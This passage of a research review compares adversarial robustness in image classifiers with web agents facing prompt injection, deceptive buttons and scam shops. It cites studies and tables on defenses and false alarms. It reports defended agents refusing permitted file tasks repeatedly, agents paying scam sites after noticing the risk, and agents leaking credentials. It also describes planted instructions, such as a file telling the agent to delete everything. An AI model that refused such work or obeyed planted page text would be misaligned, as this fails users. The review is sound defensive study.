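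### What classifiers lose today

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean and robust accuracy but omit how well an ordinary network would have done. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 robust models listed on RobustBench. The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary models of a matching design and with the best ordinary model of any design.

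| Pictures and limit on the attacker | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against matching design | Loss against best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value | 98 | 87.5% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, overall size | 20 | 91.8% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, each value | 38 | 66.6% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, each value | 30 | 73.1% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The 7.59-point loss in accuracy for CIFAR-10 is the fairest single estimate, but it is rough. Bunzel matched 96 of the 98 models with ordinary networks. For 55 of those, he used a network with a similar design because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same one. The 41 exact matches give an average loss of 7.92 points. On CIFAR-100, using only exact matches makes a bigger difference, lowering the loss from 17.47 points to 13.96.

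Even an exact match is not a controlled experiment, because the two networks may have been trained on different data. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models used extra data, which probably raised their clean accuracy and made the loss from adversarial training look smaller. Still, the average loss is close to the 7.9-point drop that Mądry and colleagues found in their direct comparison.

The loss of clean accuracy is smaller for the best networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. Its robust accuracy is 75.28%, or 73.10% under an adapted attack. The average clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models also rose, from 87.1% for those published in 2018 to 91.4% in 2024, the most recent year covered.

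Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, describe the trade-off as persistent. When they adversarially trained a large pretrained image model, 5% of its parameters received about two thirds of the training signal. They then trained only those parameters. On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy were each about three points higher than with LoRA, a common method that adjusts a large model by training a small number of added parameters. Training only a well-chosen part of a model may therefore reduce the loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks.

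Whether the loss of clean accuracy is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary model with 99.5% clean accuracy gets every attacked picture wrong, and all mistakes are equally harmful. The most robust model would then make fewer mistakes overall only if attackers had altered more than about 7% of the pictures. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which mostly encounter ordinary street signs. They warn that if robustness always lowered clean accuracy, designers might choose to do without robustness.

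### Defended agents that stop working

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reports the largest losses in agents. It tested agents built on small language models, with and without training against prompt injection, on 97 AgentDojo tasks involving files, banking, travel and workplace chat. Each agent had up to ten steps. The defenses were StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, none of which trains the model against an attacker that keeps responding to it.

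| Model | Defense | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

Mistral with SecAlign completed one of 97 tasks, while the undefended model completed 49. Many of the failures began before the agent had read any outside content. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, Llama 3 with SecAlign replied that it could not access files, although its instructions listed the tools for doing so. The software treated the refusal as an error and prompted it again, and the agent kept refusing until it ran out of steps.

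One likely cause is that the training rewarded answers that resisted the attack but left the user's task undone. In an example from Li and Zhao, the user asks for a list of a file's contents, and the file includes an instruction to delete everything. In the preferred answer, the model declines to follow the planted instruction and warns that the file looks hostile, but never gives the user the list. A model trained on many such answers may learn that refusing is a good way to respond to a task. GPT-Red's defenders and the agent in AdvSim2Real instead earn their reward by finishing the user's task despite the attack.

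Meta SecAlign shows that training against planted instructions need not make an agent much worse at ordinary tasks. It completed one task fewer than the undefended model, a difference of 1.0 percentage point. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Li and Zhao used Llama 3 as the undefended model, while Meta SecAlign is built on Llama 3.1. When they marked tool results as untrusted, as Meta intended, it completed 89.7% of tasks. But it gave little protection against the adapted attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

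### How much of the loss is real

Some of the failures may come from a mismatch between the models and the software around them. StruQ trains a model to expect special tags around instructions and data, and about 70% of the StruQ agents' first actions were unreadable to the software. Li and Zhao removed the tags before reading each action and inspected the invalid outputs by hand. They report that most had other faults, such as missing parts or refusals, but do not give counts. They describe no such check for SecAlign, the defense with the most extreme result.

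The StruQ results also fit poorly with the explanation that an early failure leads to endless retries. With StruQ, Llama 3 produced a valid first action on only 22.7% of tasks but completed 80.4%, so it usually recovered. Mistral with SecAlign produced a valid first action on more than half of tasks but completed almost none.

The completion rates may be too high. In every row, completed tasks and tasks that ran out of steps add up to 100%, which would mean that no agent ever finished with a wrong result. That seems implausible for models this small. The reported rate may instead be the share of runs in which the agent declared itself finished.

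Li and Zhao added phrases typical of attacks to about 30% of what the agents read in these tasks, so some of the later refusals may be reactions to those phrases, similar to the reliance on surface features seen earlier in chatbots. The phrases can't explain the refusals on the first step, before the agents had read anything.

The models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026. The study is good evidence that fine-tuning against injections can badly damage an agent, and that single-question tests might not reveal the damage. But it isn't a reliable estimate of how much adversarial training reduces a modern web agent's performance on ordinary tasks. In AdvSim2Real, Hashmi and colleagues found that their agent completed more clean tasks after training than before.

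Results on image classifiers suggest one reason adversarial training might improve an agent's performance on ordinary tasks. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on clean pictures when training pictures were few, especially for handwritten digits, because the attacked pictures served as extra practice. As the number of training pictures grew, the benefit shrank and eventually became a loss. Agents have practised on far fewer tasks than classifiers have pictures, so their present gains might also shrink as ordinary training improves.

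### Punishing one mistake more than the other

A developer can also account for the two kinds of mistake in the reward. DUDE, a defense against deceptive buttons and pop-ups described in *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), does this with a separate evaluator that checks every click before the agent makes it. The evaluator receives the screenshot, the task and the proposed click, then classifies the click as legitimate, useless or deceptive and outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1.

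A correct judgement earns the evaluator its stated confidence as a reward. A wrong one costs the confidence multiplied by a penalty weight:

- approving a deceptive click has a weight of 10
- rejecting a legitimate click has a weight of 1
- misjudging a useless click has a weight between 1 and 2

A further factor reduces the penalty in unclear cases.

These weights determine how likely deception must be before the evaluator should reject a click. Suppose the evaluator chooses only between "legitimate" and "deceptive", with the same confidence either way, and ignore the factor for unclear cases. If q is the probability that the click is deceptive, the expected reward is (1 − q) − 10q for approving and q − (1 − q) for rejecting. Approving is better only when q is below 2/13, or about 15%. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 50%.

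The unequal weights had the intended effect. The trained evaluator approved 9.75% of deceptive clicks, compared with 27.53% when Zhang and colleagues removed the weights. Its overall accuracy was also slightly higher with the weights, at 55.9% instead of 51.4%, but it was still wrong almost half the time.

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark of 1,407 annotated screenshots, of which 497 contain a deceptive element. They tested three agents on 200 tasks, with evaluators of two sizes. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the share in which the agent clicked something deceptive.

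| Agent | No defense | Small evaluator | Large evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.5% / 2.0% | 33.5% / 0% | 63.5% / 0.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 43.5% / 23.5% | 35.5% / 0% | 58.0% / 1.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 9.5% / 4.0% | 36.5% / 2.5% | 60.5% / 1.5% |

Task completion rose with DUDE in five of the six comparisons. This may not mean the defense is harmless to ordinary tasks, because two of the undefended agents could hardly do them. GLM-4.6V-Flash failed about 86% of the tasks by clicking parts of the page that did nothing, and it was rarely deceived because it rarely clicked anything relevant. The evaluator helped mostly by rejecting useless clicks and letting the agent try again. An evaluator with no training on deception might have helped nearly as much, but the experiment didn't test one.

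UI-TARS is the informative case because it was competent enough to be deceived often. The small evaluator stopped all the deceptive clicks but lowered task completion from 43.5% to 35.5%, probably because it also rejected good clicks. The large evaluator stopped nearly as many deceptive clicks and raised task completion. This suggests that the effect on task completion depends heavily on how well the evaluator distinguishes deceptive clicks from good ones, just as a more reliable clue relaxes the bound in the shop example.

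The reported step counts cast some doubt on all these comparisons and make the gains in task completion hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues state that every agent had at most three steps per task, but the undefended agents averaged between 16 and 29 steps and the defended ones between 3 and 7. They count a run that ends in a deceptive click as ten steps, but that can't explain averages of 16 or more. Perhaps the agents ran under a different limit, or the paper uses "step" in more than one sense.

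The scoring software has a category for legitimate clicks that the evaluator wrongly rejects on ordinary pages, but the paper does not report how often this happened. That rate would measure over-refusal directly, unlike the task completion rate, which may rise even as an agent becomes more suspicious if it also becomes more skilled.

### False alarms on ordinary pages

WARD, the guard model trained against an adapting attacker, has one of the lowest published false-alarm rates. Cao and colleagues ran it alongside a GPT-4o agent on 802 ordinary WebArena tasks with 7,605 steps in total.

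| Guard | Steps wrongly flagged | Loss of task completion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard, smaller | 7.17% | 5.91 |
| WebAgentGuard, larger | 13.12% | 7.88 |
| WARD, smaller | 0.26% | 0.37 |
| WARD, larger | 0.25% | 0.25 |

Cao and colleagues' training data probably helped, because for each attack they inserted into a page, they also made a harmless version in which the same model wrote ordinary text for the same kind of banner, pop-up or message. The guard therefore couldn't succeed by flagging every banner, or everything written in that model's style. These pairs are close to the matched pairs that would be needed to tell whether an agent reacts only to the style of generated scams.

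WARD's low rate applies only to planted instructions on pages like these. Retraining enabled it to stop pop-ups with innocent-looking requests, but also made it flag many harmless pop-ups.

A false-alarm rate per step also understates the effect on a whole task. The tasks in this test averaged about nine or ten steps, so if false alarms were independent, a rate of 7.17% per step would interrupt about half of all tasks, and a rate of 0.25% would interrupt about 2%. The smaller WebAgentGuard lowered completion by only 5.91 points, perhaps because many alarms came in runs that would have failed anyway. That would still be a large loss for a weak agent. Zhang and colleagues cite success rates of 14% to 16% for GPT-4 agents on WebArena, and 5.91 points would be more than a third of such an agent's successes.

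### When scams are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when nearly every shop is honest. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 purchases, five of them at scam shops. If it catches four of the scams but wrongly stops at 5% of the honest shops, it also blocks about 50 legitimate purchases. Only four of its roughly 54 alarms are real, so the user learns that more than nine in ten are false.

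| Honest shops wrongly blocked | Honest purchases lost | Scams caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 4 | 7% |
| 2.5% | 25 | 4 | 14% |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4 | 80% |

The 2.5% row is roughly what a false-alarm rate of 0.25% per step would produce over a ten-step purchase.

Whether avoiding four scams justifies losing 50 purchases depends on how much harm each mistake does. DUDE weights a deceptive click ten times as heavily as a wrongly rejected legitimate click, so the four avoided scams count for 40 and the lost purchases for 50, which means the user would be slightly better off without the defense. If the average scam did a hundred times as much harm as a lost purchase, the defense would clearly be worthwhile. A developer could also make each false alarm less harmful by having the agent ask the user to confirm instead of abandoning the purchase, although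 users may stop reading warnings that are nearly always wrong.

Datasets rarely reflect how uncommon scams are. More than a third of the screenshots in DUDE's benchmark contain a deceptive element, about half of WARD's training examples are attacks, and ScamWorld has 363 fraudulent sites and 53 honest ones. Including this many attacks is a sensible way to get enough to study, but overall accuracy on such a mixture is a poor guide to ordinary use. An agent that raises false alarms on 5% of honest sites would have about a 7% chance of raising none on ScamWorld's 53. Measuring a false-alarm rate near 0.1% would take thousands of honest sites.

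Those shops should include some that look suspicious for innocent reasons, because false alarms affect such shops most. An agent that has learned to treat bank transfers as a sign of fraud will refuse to buy from the small traders who ask for them on every visit, and if many shoppers use the same agent, those traders could lose much of their business.

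## Deception has no fixed perturbation set and no label on the page

An honest small trader and a scammer can have identical pages, so measuring false alarms requires outside information about which shops are honest. Image researchers avoided this problem by assuming that a small change to an image doesn't change its correct label, but that assumption fails for shop pages.

### The assumption behind the pixel cap

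An attack on an image classifier counts as a success if the change stays within the cap and the classifier's answer changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that this definition relies on an assumption about the correct answer. If O(x) is the label that people would give to picture x, the assumption is

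O(x + δ) = O(x) for every permitted change δ

Capping the size of a perturbation preserves the picture's label, so every attacked picture has a known label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that Goodfellow and colleagues chose this cap in 2014 as an easy-to-score toy problem, hoping its solutions would carry over to other problems.

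Even for pictures, the cap on the size of a change is only a rough guide to whether the meaning changes. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly affects how it looks but changes many colour values a lot. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch that have the same Euclidean size. One adds invisible noise, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple.

A better distance would be hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always puts pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label every picture correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

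The assumption that an attacked picture still fits its label mostly holds when the cap on perturbation size is small. One estimate is that about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fit their label, but it comes from a study with only three participants. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that the attacks used in training produce such pictures.

### When one word changes the answer

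One of the scam sites that Wu and colleagues rebuilt asks for a $150 deposit on a rental and states that the deposit is not credited toward the rent. Without the word "not", the page would describe an ordinary deposit. A cap on the number of changed words would allow that one-word change but forbid an honest shop from rewriting its product descriptions.

The same words can also be true on one site and false on another. "40 in stock at our Leeds warehouse" is true if the warehouse exists and the kettles are in it. A picture's label depends only on the picture, so y = O(x), but whether a shop is honest depends on both the page x and facts about the world w, so y = O(x, w). Two identical pages can therefore have different labels, however small the perturbation set is.

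Planted instructions come much closer to fitting the assumption from image training that an attack leaves the right answer unchanged. If a review tells the agent to add a gift card, the user still wants only a kettle, so the right action stays the same as long as the task is still possible. A pre-ticked warranty adds a step but does not change the goal. A false claim about stock can change the right action from buying to stopping. Lessons from image training should therefore carry over best to planted instructions and worst to scams.

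Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why attacks on chatbots have no equivalent of the cap on changes to an image. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack on a classifier, so image researchers had to keep the attacker close to the original picture. A harmful answer from a chatbot is harmful whatever the prompt was, so researchers let the attacker write anything, but this leaves them without a common limit for comparing defenses. Fake shops are an even harder case, because the attacker can write anything and the right answer also depends on facts that are not on the page.

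### Attackers who start from nothing

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that the cap described real attackers, even for images. They sorted attackers by what each attacker has to preserve. The table gives their examples and a web counterpart for each.

| The attacker's input must | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Web counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | No convincing case found | A product photo with invisible changes |
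| Keep the content of a given original | A pirated boxing match that viewers can still enjoy | A real shop page with a planted review |
| Look unsuspicious to people | A disguise that gets past security guards | A fake shop that shoppers find plausible |
| Carry certain content | Spam that still delivers its advert | A page that still collects a payment |
| Meet no condition | Unlocking a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition | A page that only agents will visit |

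A fake shop usually has to look plausible and collect a payment, but it does not have to resemble any particular original. The scammer can build it from scratch, just as a spammer can write a new message.

Researchers often justified studying small changes to images by describing an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that such an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Likewise, a scammer doesn't need a clever attack on the language model if a false claim about what is in stock is enough to get the agent to pay.

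They also tested the handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, the best defense at the time against small changes to each pixel. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, every attack succeeded. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the classifier, after a median of six attempts and without access to the network.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest with no cap on how much an attacker may change a picture. A model has to tell birds from bicycles, and an attacker may submit any picture that human judges unanimously agree is one or the other. The model may abstain on any attack, but it must correctly classify at least 80% of a set of clean pictures. The defense fails if the model makes a single confident mistake. Because an attack need not be a small change to a picture that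 already has a label, people must label every attack, and the proposal limits each team to ten a day.

Requiring judges to agree unanimously makes the labels reliable by excluding ambiguous pictures. The same rule would fail for shops, because ten careful people might all mistake a well-copied fake shop for an honest one. The option to abstain is more useful to a web agent, which could ask its user before paying.

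### Models that ignore real changes

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when the picture changes. If the permitted changes are large enough to alter what the picture shows, the network learns to keep an answer that has become wrong, which researchers call excessive invariance.

Ordinary networks already have the problem to some degree. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) constructed pictures of entirely different things to which a network assigns exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. A follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), found that digit classifiers trained to resist small changes were even worse at noticing when the digit itself had changed. The extreme case is a classifier that gives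 every picture the same answer, so no attack can change its output.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect by altering handwritten digits until people read them differently. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Forty people labelled the altered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

One of the classifiers tested came with a mathematical proof that it labels at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it is based on the assumption that the original label still applies after the change.

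Adversarial training made the problem worse in a direct comparison. Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on digits that people read differently after automatic changes of up to 0.3. An ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a PGD-trained network never did. That limit is about ten times the usual 8/255 for photographs. They used digits because networks can't yet withstand such large changes to photographs, so the same effect on photographs is mostly a prediction.

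The effect also occurs in text, where there is no pixel cap. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT, an older language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A synonym attack swaps words for similar ones and succeeds if the model wrongly changes its answer. An antonym attack swaps one word for its opposite and succeeds if the model wrongly keeps its answer.

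| Training | Accuracy | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial (A2T) | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced, with synonyms and antonyms | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

The SAFER row shows the trade-off, which accuracy on clean sentences does not reveal. The trade-off is not inevitable, since A2T made synonym attacks less successful without making antonym attacks more successful. Balanced training pulls the model's representations of a sentence and its synonym version together and pushes the antonym version away. It lowered the success rates of both attacks compared with ordinary training, but protected less well against synonym attacks than SAFER did. Some of the successful antonym attacks may be spurious, because replacing a word with its opposite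 does not always change the relation between two sentences.

### The agent that ignores a true notice

Suppose the user's limit is £40 and the kettle costs £34 when the agent puts it in the basket, but a notice at checkout says the price has risen to £44. The agent should stop. It should also stop if the notice says the maker has recalled this model because its handle overheats. An agent that has learned to ignore every notice would buy the kettle in both cases, though it would also score well against planted instructions.

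The design of AdvSim2Real could encourage this habit. Hashmi and colleagues always leave the first page of a task clean, and the attacker's notice appears only after the agent has acted. The agent could learn to obey what it reads at the start and disregard whatever appears later. It might then ignore real price changes, which often appear late, at checkout. When the trained agent finished its form despite the notice to click "Reset all", it may have recognised that the notice conflicted with the task, or it may have been ignoring late notices in general.

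One remedy, suggested by the balanced training of Chen and colleagues, is to use genuine notices in training as well as in tests. Developers could pair each genuine notice with a false one on the same subject and at the same step, and reward the agent for changing its plan when the notice is true. Chen and colleagues worked with pairs of sentences, so it is an open question whether an agent would improve on both kinds of notice.

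### The best possible judgement from a page

When scam and honest pages overlap, no agent can avoid mistakes, however good its training. Suppose half of the shops it visits are honest and half are scams, and it decides from the page alone. Any fixed rule amounts to choosing a set A of pages to trust. Let H(A) be the share of honest shops whose pages are in A, and S(A) the share of scams whose pages are in A. The rule wrongly rejects 1 − H(A) of the honest shops and wrongly trusts S(A) of the scams, so

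error = ½ × (1 − H(A)) + ½ × S(A) = ½ × [1 − (H(A) − S(A))]

The best rule makes H(A) − S(A) as large as possible. The largest possible value is the total variation distance between honest and scam pages, written TV. It is 0 if the two kinds of page are equally common in every form, and 1 if no page could be either. Therefore

lowest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Suppose the agent can see only whether a shop looks polished, and that 90% of honest shops and 70% of scams do. TV is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so the lowest error is 40%. The agent reaches it by trusting only polished shops, which rejects 10% of honest shops and accepts 70% of scams. If scammers improve their pages until 90% look polished, TV is 0 and the lowest error is 50%, the same as a coin toss. If they went further and made every scam look polished, the lowest error would fall to 45%, because any unpolished shop would have to be honest.

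Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove a more general version in which an attacker may alter the inputs. They pair examples of one class with examples of the other, and count a pair as indistinguishable if permitted changes could turn both into the same input. Let C be the smallest share of distinguishable pairs across all possible matchings. The lowest possible error is then ½ × (1 − C). If the attacker can't change anything, C equals TV. If the attacker can make the two examples in every pair identical, the lowest possible error is 50%.

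On CIFAR-10, where the classes are far apart, Bhagoji and colleagues found that actual networks performed well below this limit, so more data and better training can still help. A perfectly copied shop page doesn't contain the information needed to tell it from the real one, so a larger model or more training on pages can't help. Evidence from outside the page can help, because extra information never lowers the total variation distance (TV).

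The calculation changes when scams are rare. If five in 1,000 shops are scams, an agent that trusts every shop is wrong only 0.5% of the time. In the original polish example, about 1.5% of unpolished shops and 0.4% of polished ones would be scams. If every mistake were equally harmful, the agent should still buy from both kinds of shop. Rejecting unpolished shops would be worthwhile only if falling for a scam did more than about 66 times as much harm as missing a purchase from an honest shop.

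### Who decides that a generated page is deceptive

A language model can write a page for a fake kettle shop in seconds, but because the shop doesn't exist, there are no facts to make its claims about stock true or false. To label the page as deceptive or honest, a developer has to invent those facts too. One way is to write a hidden record for each shop, stating who owns the account, what is in stock and what the buyer will receive, and then generate the page from it. The shop is deceptive if the page contradicts the record in a way that would harm the buyer.

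Asking another model to judge the finished page is easier but less reliable. Rando and colleagues warn that model judges perform worse than human judges, that attackers can fool them, and that a defense resembling the judge can score almost perfectly yet fail in the cases the judge gets wrong. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn the judge's mistakes, and testing it with the same judge would not reveal them.

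The labels in ScamWorld have a better basis because they start from reports, which reflect what happened to people, and a page may not show that. Wu and colleagues began with sites that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported as scams. Two experts then classified 3,416 captured pages by type of fraud, and a third settled disagreements.

Simulated sites create another difficulty, because the simulator can make an attacker's notice true. If the attacker adds "the price is now £44" and the simulator then charges £44, the notice is accurate and the agent is right to stop, but if the checkout still charges £34, the notice is false. A hidden record of the real price, which the attacker can't edit, would show whether the notice is true.

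### Checking that the task is still possible

In AdvSim2Real, the attacker earns credit when the agent fails, even if the attacker's notice made the task impossible. The attacker could therefore learn to block tasks instead of misleading the agent, and the agent would lose reward for failing impossible tasks.

A developer can check that the task can still be completed on the altered page by running a fixed script written with knowledge of the attack. A program can then inspect the result. In the browser version of the AdvSim2Real test, for instance, it checks that the submitted values are right, the protected fields are unchanged, and the agent did not use a forbidden button. GPT-Red's validity checks serve a similar purpose.

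When a shop is a scam, completing the purchase is the wrong outcome, so the developer needs another way to make the task feasible. They could put an honest shop selling the same kettle elsewhere in the simulated web, or give full credit for stopping and telling the user why. They must also check separately that the agent can find a reason to stop.

### What an agent learns from pages without evidence

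Suppose a developer generates scam and honest shops that look exactly alike, and the agent scores +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. If s is the share of scams in training, always stopping earns an average of 2s − 1 and always buying earns 1 − 2s. The agent therefore does best by always stopping if s is above one half and always buying if it is below. This teaches it how common scams are in its training data, but not how to recognise one. On ScamWorld, where most sites are fraudulent, always stopping would be right 87% of the time.

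Generated pages are rarely identical, and the agent may find accidental differences such as the generator's style. A separate classifier can partly check for differences. If its accuracy on a balanced set of new pages is a, the error limit implies that TV is at least 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 60% implies a TV of at least 0.2. The developer would still have to find out whether the classifier uses real evidence or an accident of generation. A score near 50% doesn't prove that the evidence is absent, because a better classifier might find it.

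If neither people nor strong models can tell the matched pages apart, the developer should not reward the agent for guessing right. It is better to teach the agent to handle that uncertainty, perhaps by asking the user or choosing a payment method that allows refunds.

### Whether real scams leave evidence

One objection is that perfect copies are rare. Scammers have to send the money to an account they control, and few can use the real shop's web address. The fake ALDI shop had a throwaway web address and invented seals. If most scams contain clues like these, TV is high and an agent has plenty to learn from.

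ScamWorld only partly supports this. Each scam site shows a sign of fraud before the harmful step. For about half of the sites, the collected pages already contained at least part of that sign. Wu and colleagues added it to the rest, using documented cases.

This does not mean that half of all scams are undetectable. Many of the captured copies lacked a checkout, where the missing sign might have appeared. A site without the main sign may also have had others. But the researchers chose sites with an identifiable fraudulent claim or condition, so scams that leave less evidence are probably underrepresented.

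The agents' behaviour suggests that weaker clues are often enough. Of the 1,700 runs in which an agent stopped and warned the user, 817 ended before any of the decisive evidence was on screen. The agents also completed 94% to 100% of the tasks on honest sites, so they were not suspicious of everything. But some fake trust signals appear only on ScamWorld's scam sites, so an agent could be reacting to how the researchers built those sites. When the researchers removed invented reviews, seals and team pages, detection fell by 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

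Common signs of deception may also disappear once agents rely on them, since a scammer can remove a careless claim or a fake seal in minutes.

A better test of the objection would capture reported scam sites, including their checkout pages, while they are still online, and add nothing to them. It would pair each one with an honest shop selling similar goods and ask people and models to tell them apart from the pages alone. Their accuracy would put a lower bound on TV for real scams, and repeating the test every few months would show whether scammers were removing the clues.

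## Agents can investigate, reason and act over many steps

No agent can reliably tell a well-copied shop from the real one by its page alone, but an agent can do more than an image classifier, which must give one label to one picture. It can reason before it acts, look for evidence elsewhere, ask its user, refuse one step and continue with the rest, and give a page's text less authority than its user's request. If agents use these abilities well, they can withstand more than we would expect from the record of image classifiers. However, a task with many steps also gives an attacker many chances to deceive the agent.

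### Agents recognise most scams when asked

ScamWorld provides the best evidence on whether agents use what they know. Wu and colleagues gave six models 377 tasks on the 363 rebuilt scam sites, for a total of 2,262 runs. They also gave them tasks on the 53 honest sites. Each agent started on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental or buying an online course, and could take up to 60 actions. A run counted as a deception if the agent took the harmful final step, such as making the payment, even if it warned the user afterwards. In a separate experiment on the same sites, the researchers asked the agents to explore each site and say whether it was legitimate or a scam.

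| Model | Deceived during the task | Stopped and warned the user | Honest tasks completed | Scams recognised when asked | Honest sites called scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
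| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

Qwen3.8 Flash recognised almost every scam when asked, but took the harmful step in 18% of its tasks. Across all six models, the agents recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them.

The question suggests that the site may be a scam, so these scores don't prove that the agents had noticed the fraud while working. The scores may also overstate how well the agents understood the fraud. On a sample of 80 sites, the models nearly always cited a fake trust signal, such as an invented review or seal, but named the actual fraud on only 33% to 51% of them. Still, no model called more than 9% of the honest sites scams, so the agents weren't calling every site a scam.

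### Noticing the risk and paying anyway

The records of individual runs show more directly that noticing a risk is not enough to stop an agent from being deceived. In 220 of the 492 deceived runs, the agent mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. One site asked for 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100 roubles. The agent described these terms accurately and still paid. On an investment site that promised a return of 8000% after 450 days, five of the six models invested the user's $200.

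Agents that went ahead after expressing concern usually cited the user's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as approval of an unexpected fee. Agents that stopped often read the same kind of request as not authorising the site's terms, and said so in 1,230 of the 1,700 runs that ended in a warning. On 105 tasks, different models reported the same main concern but made opposite decisions. These are the agents' own explanations, which may not be the real causes of their decisions.

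Agents also took the final step in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Even after raising a concern, they went ahead in 23% of payment runs (328 of 1,433) and 0.8% of the others (3 of 360), possibly because developers have taught models to guard secrets, whereas a payment is often what the user requested.

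Agents were less careful with passwords in *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on fictional services. When the user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in, the agents sent account details to an unauthorised destination in 20% to 77% of phishing runs, depending on the model. The only sign of danger in these runs was often a small detail in the address, so ScamWorld's 2% may partly reflect how conspicuous its phishing pages were.

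### What one sentence changed

For three of the models, Wu and colleagues then added a sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. The deception rate fell from about 25% to about 1% overall, and from 34% to 2% on payment tasks. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no overall effect, because it turned 77 deceptions into warnings but also 61 warnings into deceptions.

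Without the warning, the three models had completed every task on the honest sites, but with it they failed five of 159. Five failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If five in 1,000 purchases are at scam shops, as in the earlier example, then at these rates the warning would prevent about one deception and lose about 31 honest purchases per 1,000 purchases.

Together, these results suggest that when such agents fail, they often have the knowledge they need but don't use it. Showing them thousands more scam pages may therefore help less than training them to decide what their users have authorised. A developer could write pairs of tasks in which a shop charges the same extra fee, but the user has agreed to it in only one task in each pair. The agent would earn its reward by paying in that task and stopping in the other.

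The reward should depend on what the agent does, because an agent can express suspicion and still do harm. *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which four older models were given made-up personal details and sent to 91 fake sites. Even when the agents were told to stop and consider whether a site was safe before submitting anything, they gave away critical data, such as a card number or password, in 35.9% of the sessions in which they called the site suspicious. The suspicion may have come too late in some sessions, since one agent expressed it only in its closing message.

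This makes the results from image classifiers too pessimistic a guide to what an agent still has to learn, since an undefended classifier can't correct its answer in response to a better question. But the researchers didn't change ScamWorld's sites after adding the warning, and a scammer who expected agents to be warned could rewrite the terms to look more ordinary.

### When longer reasoning helps

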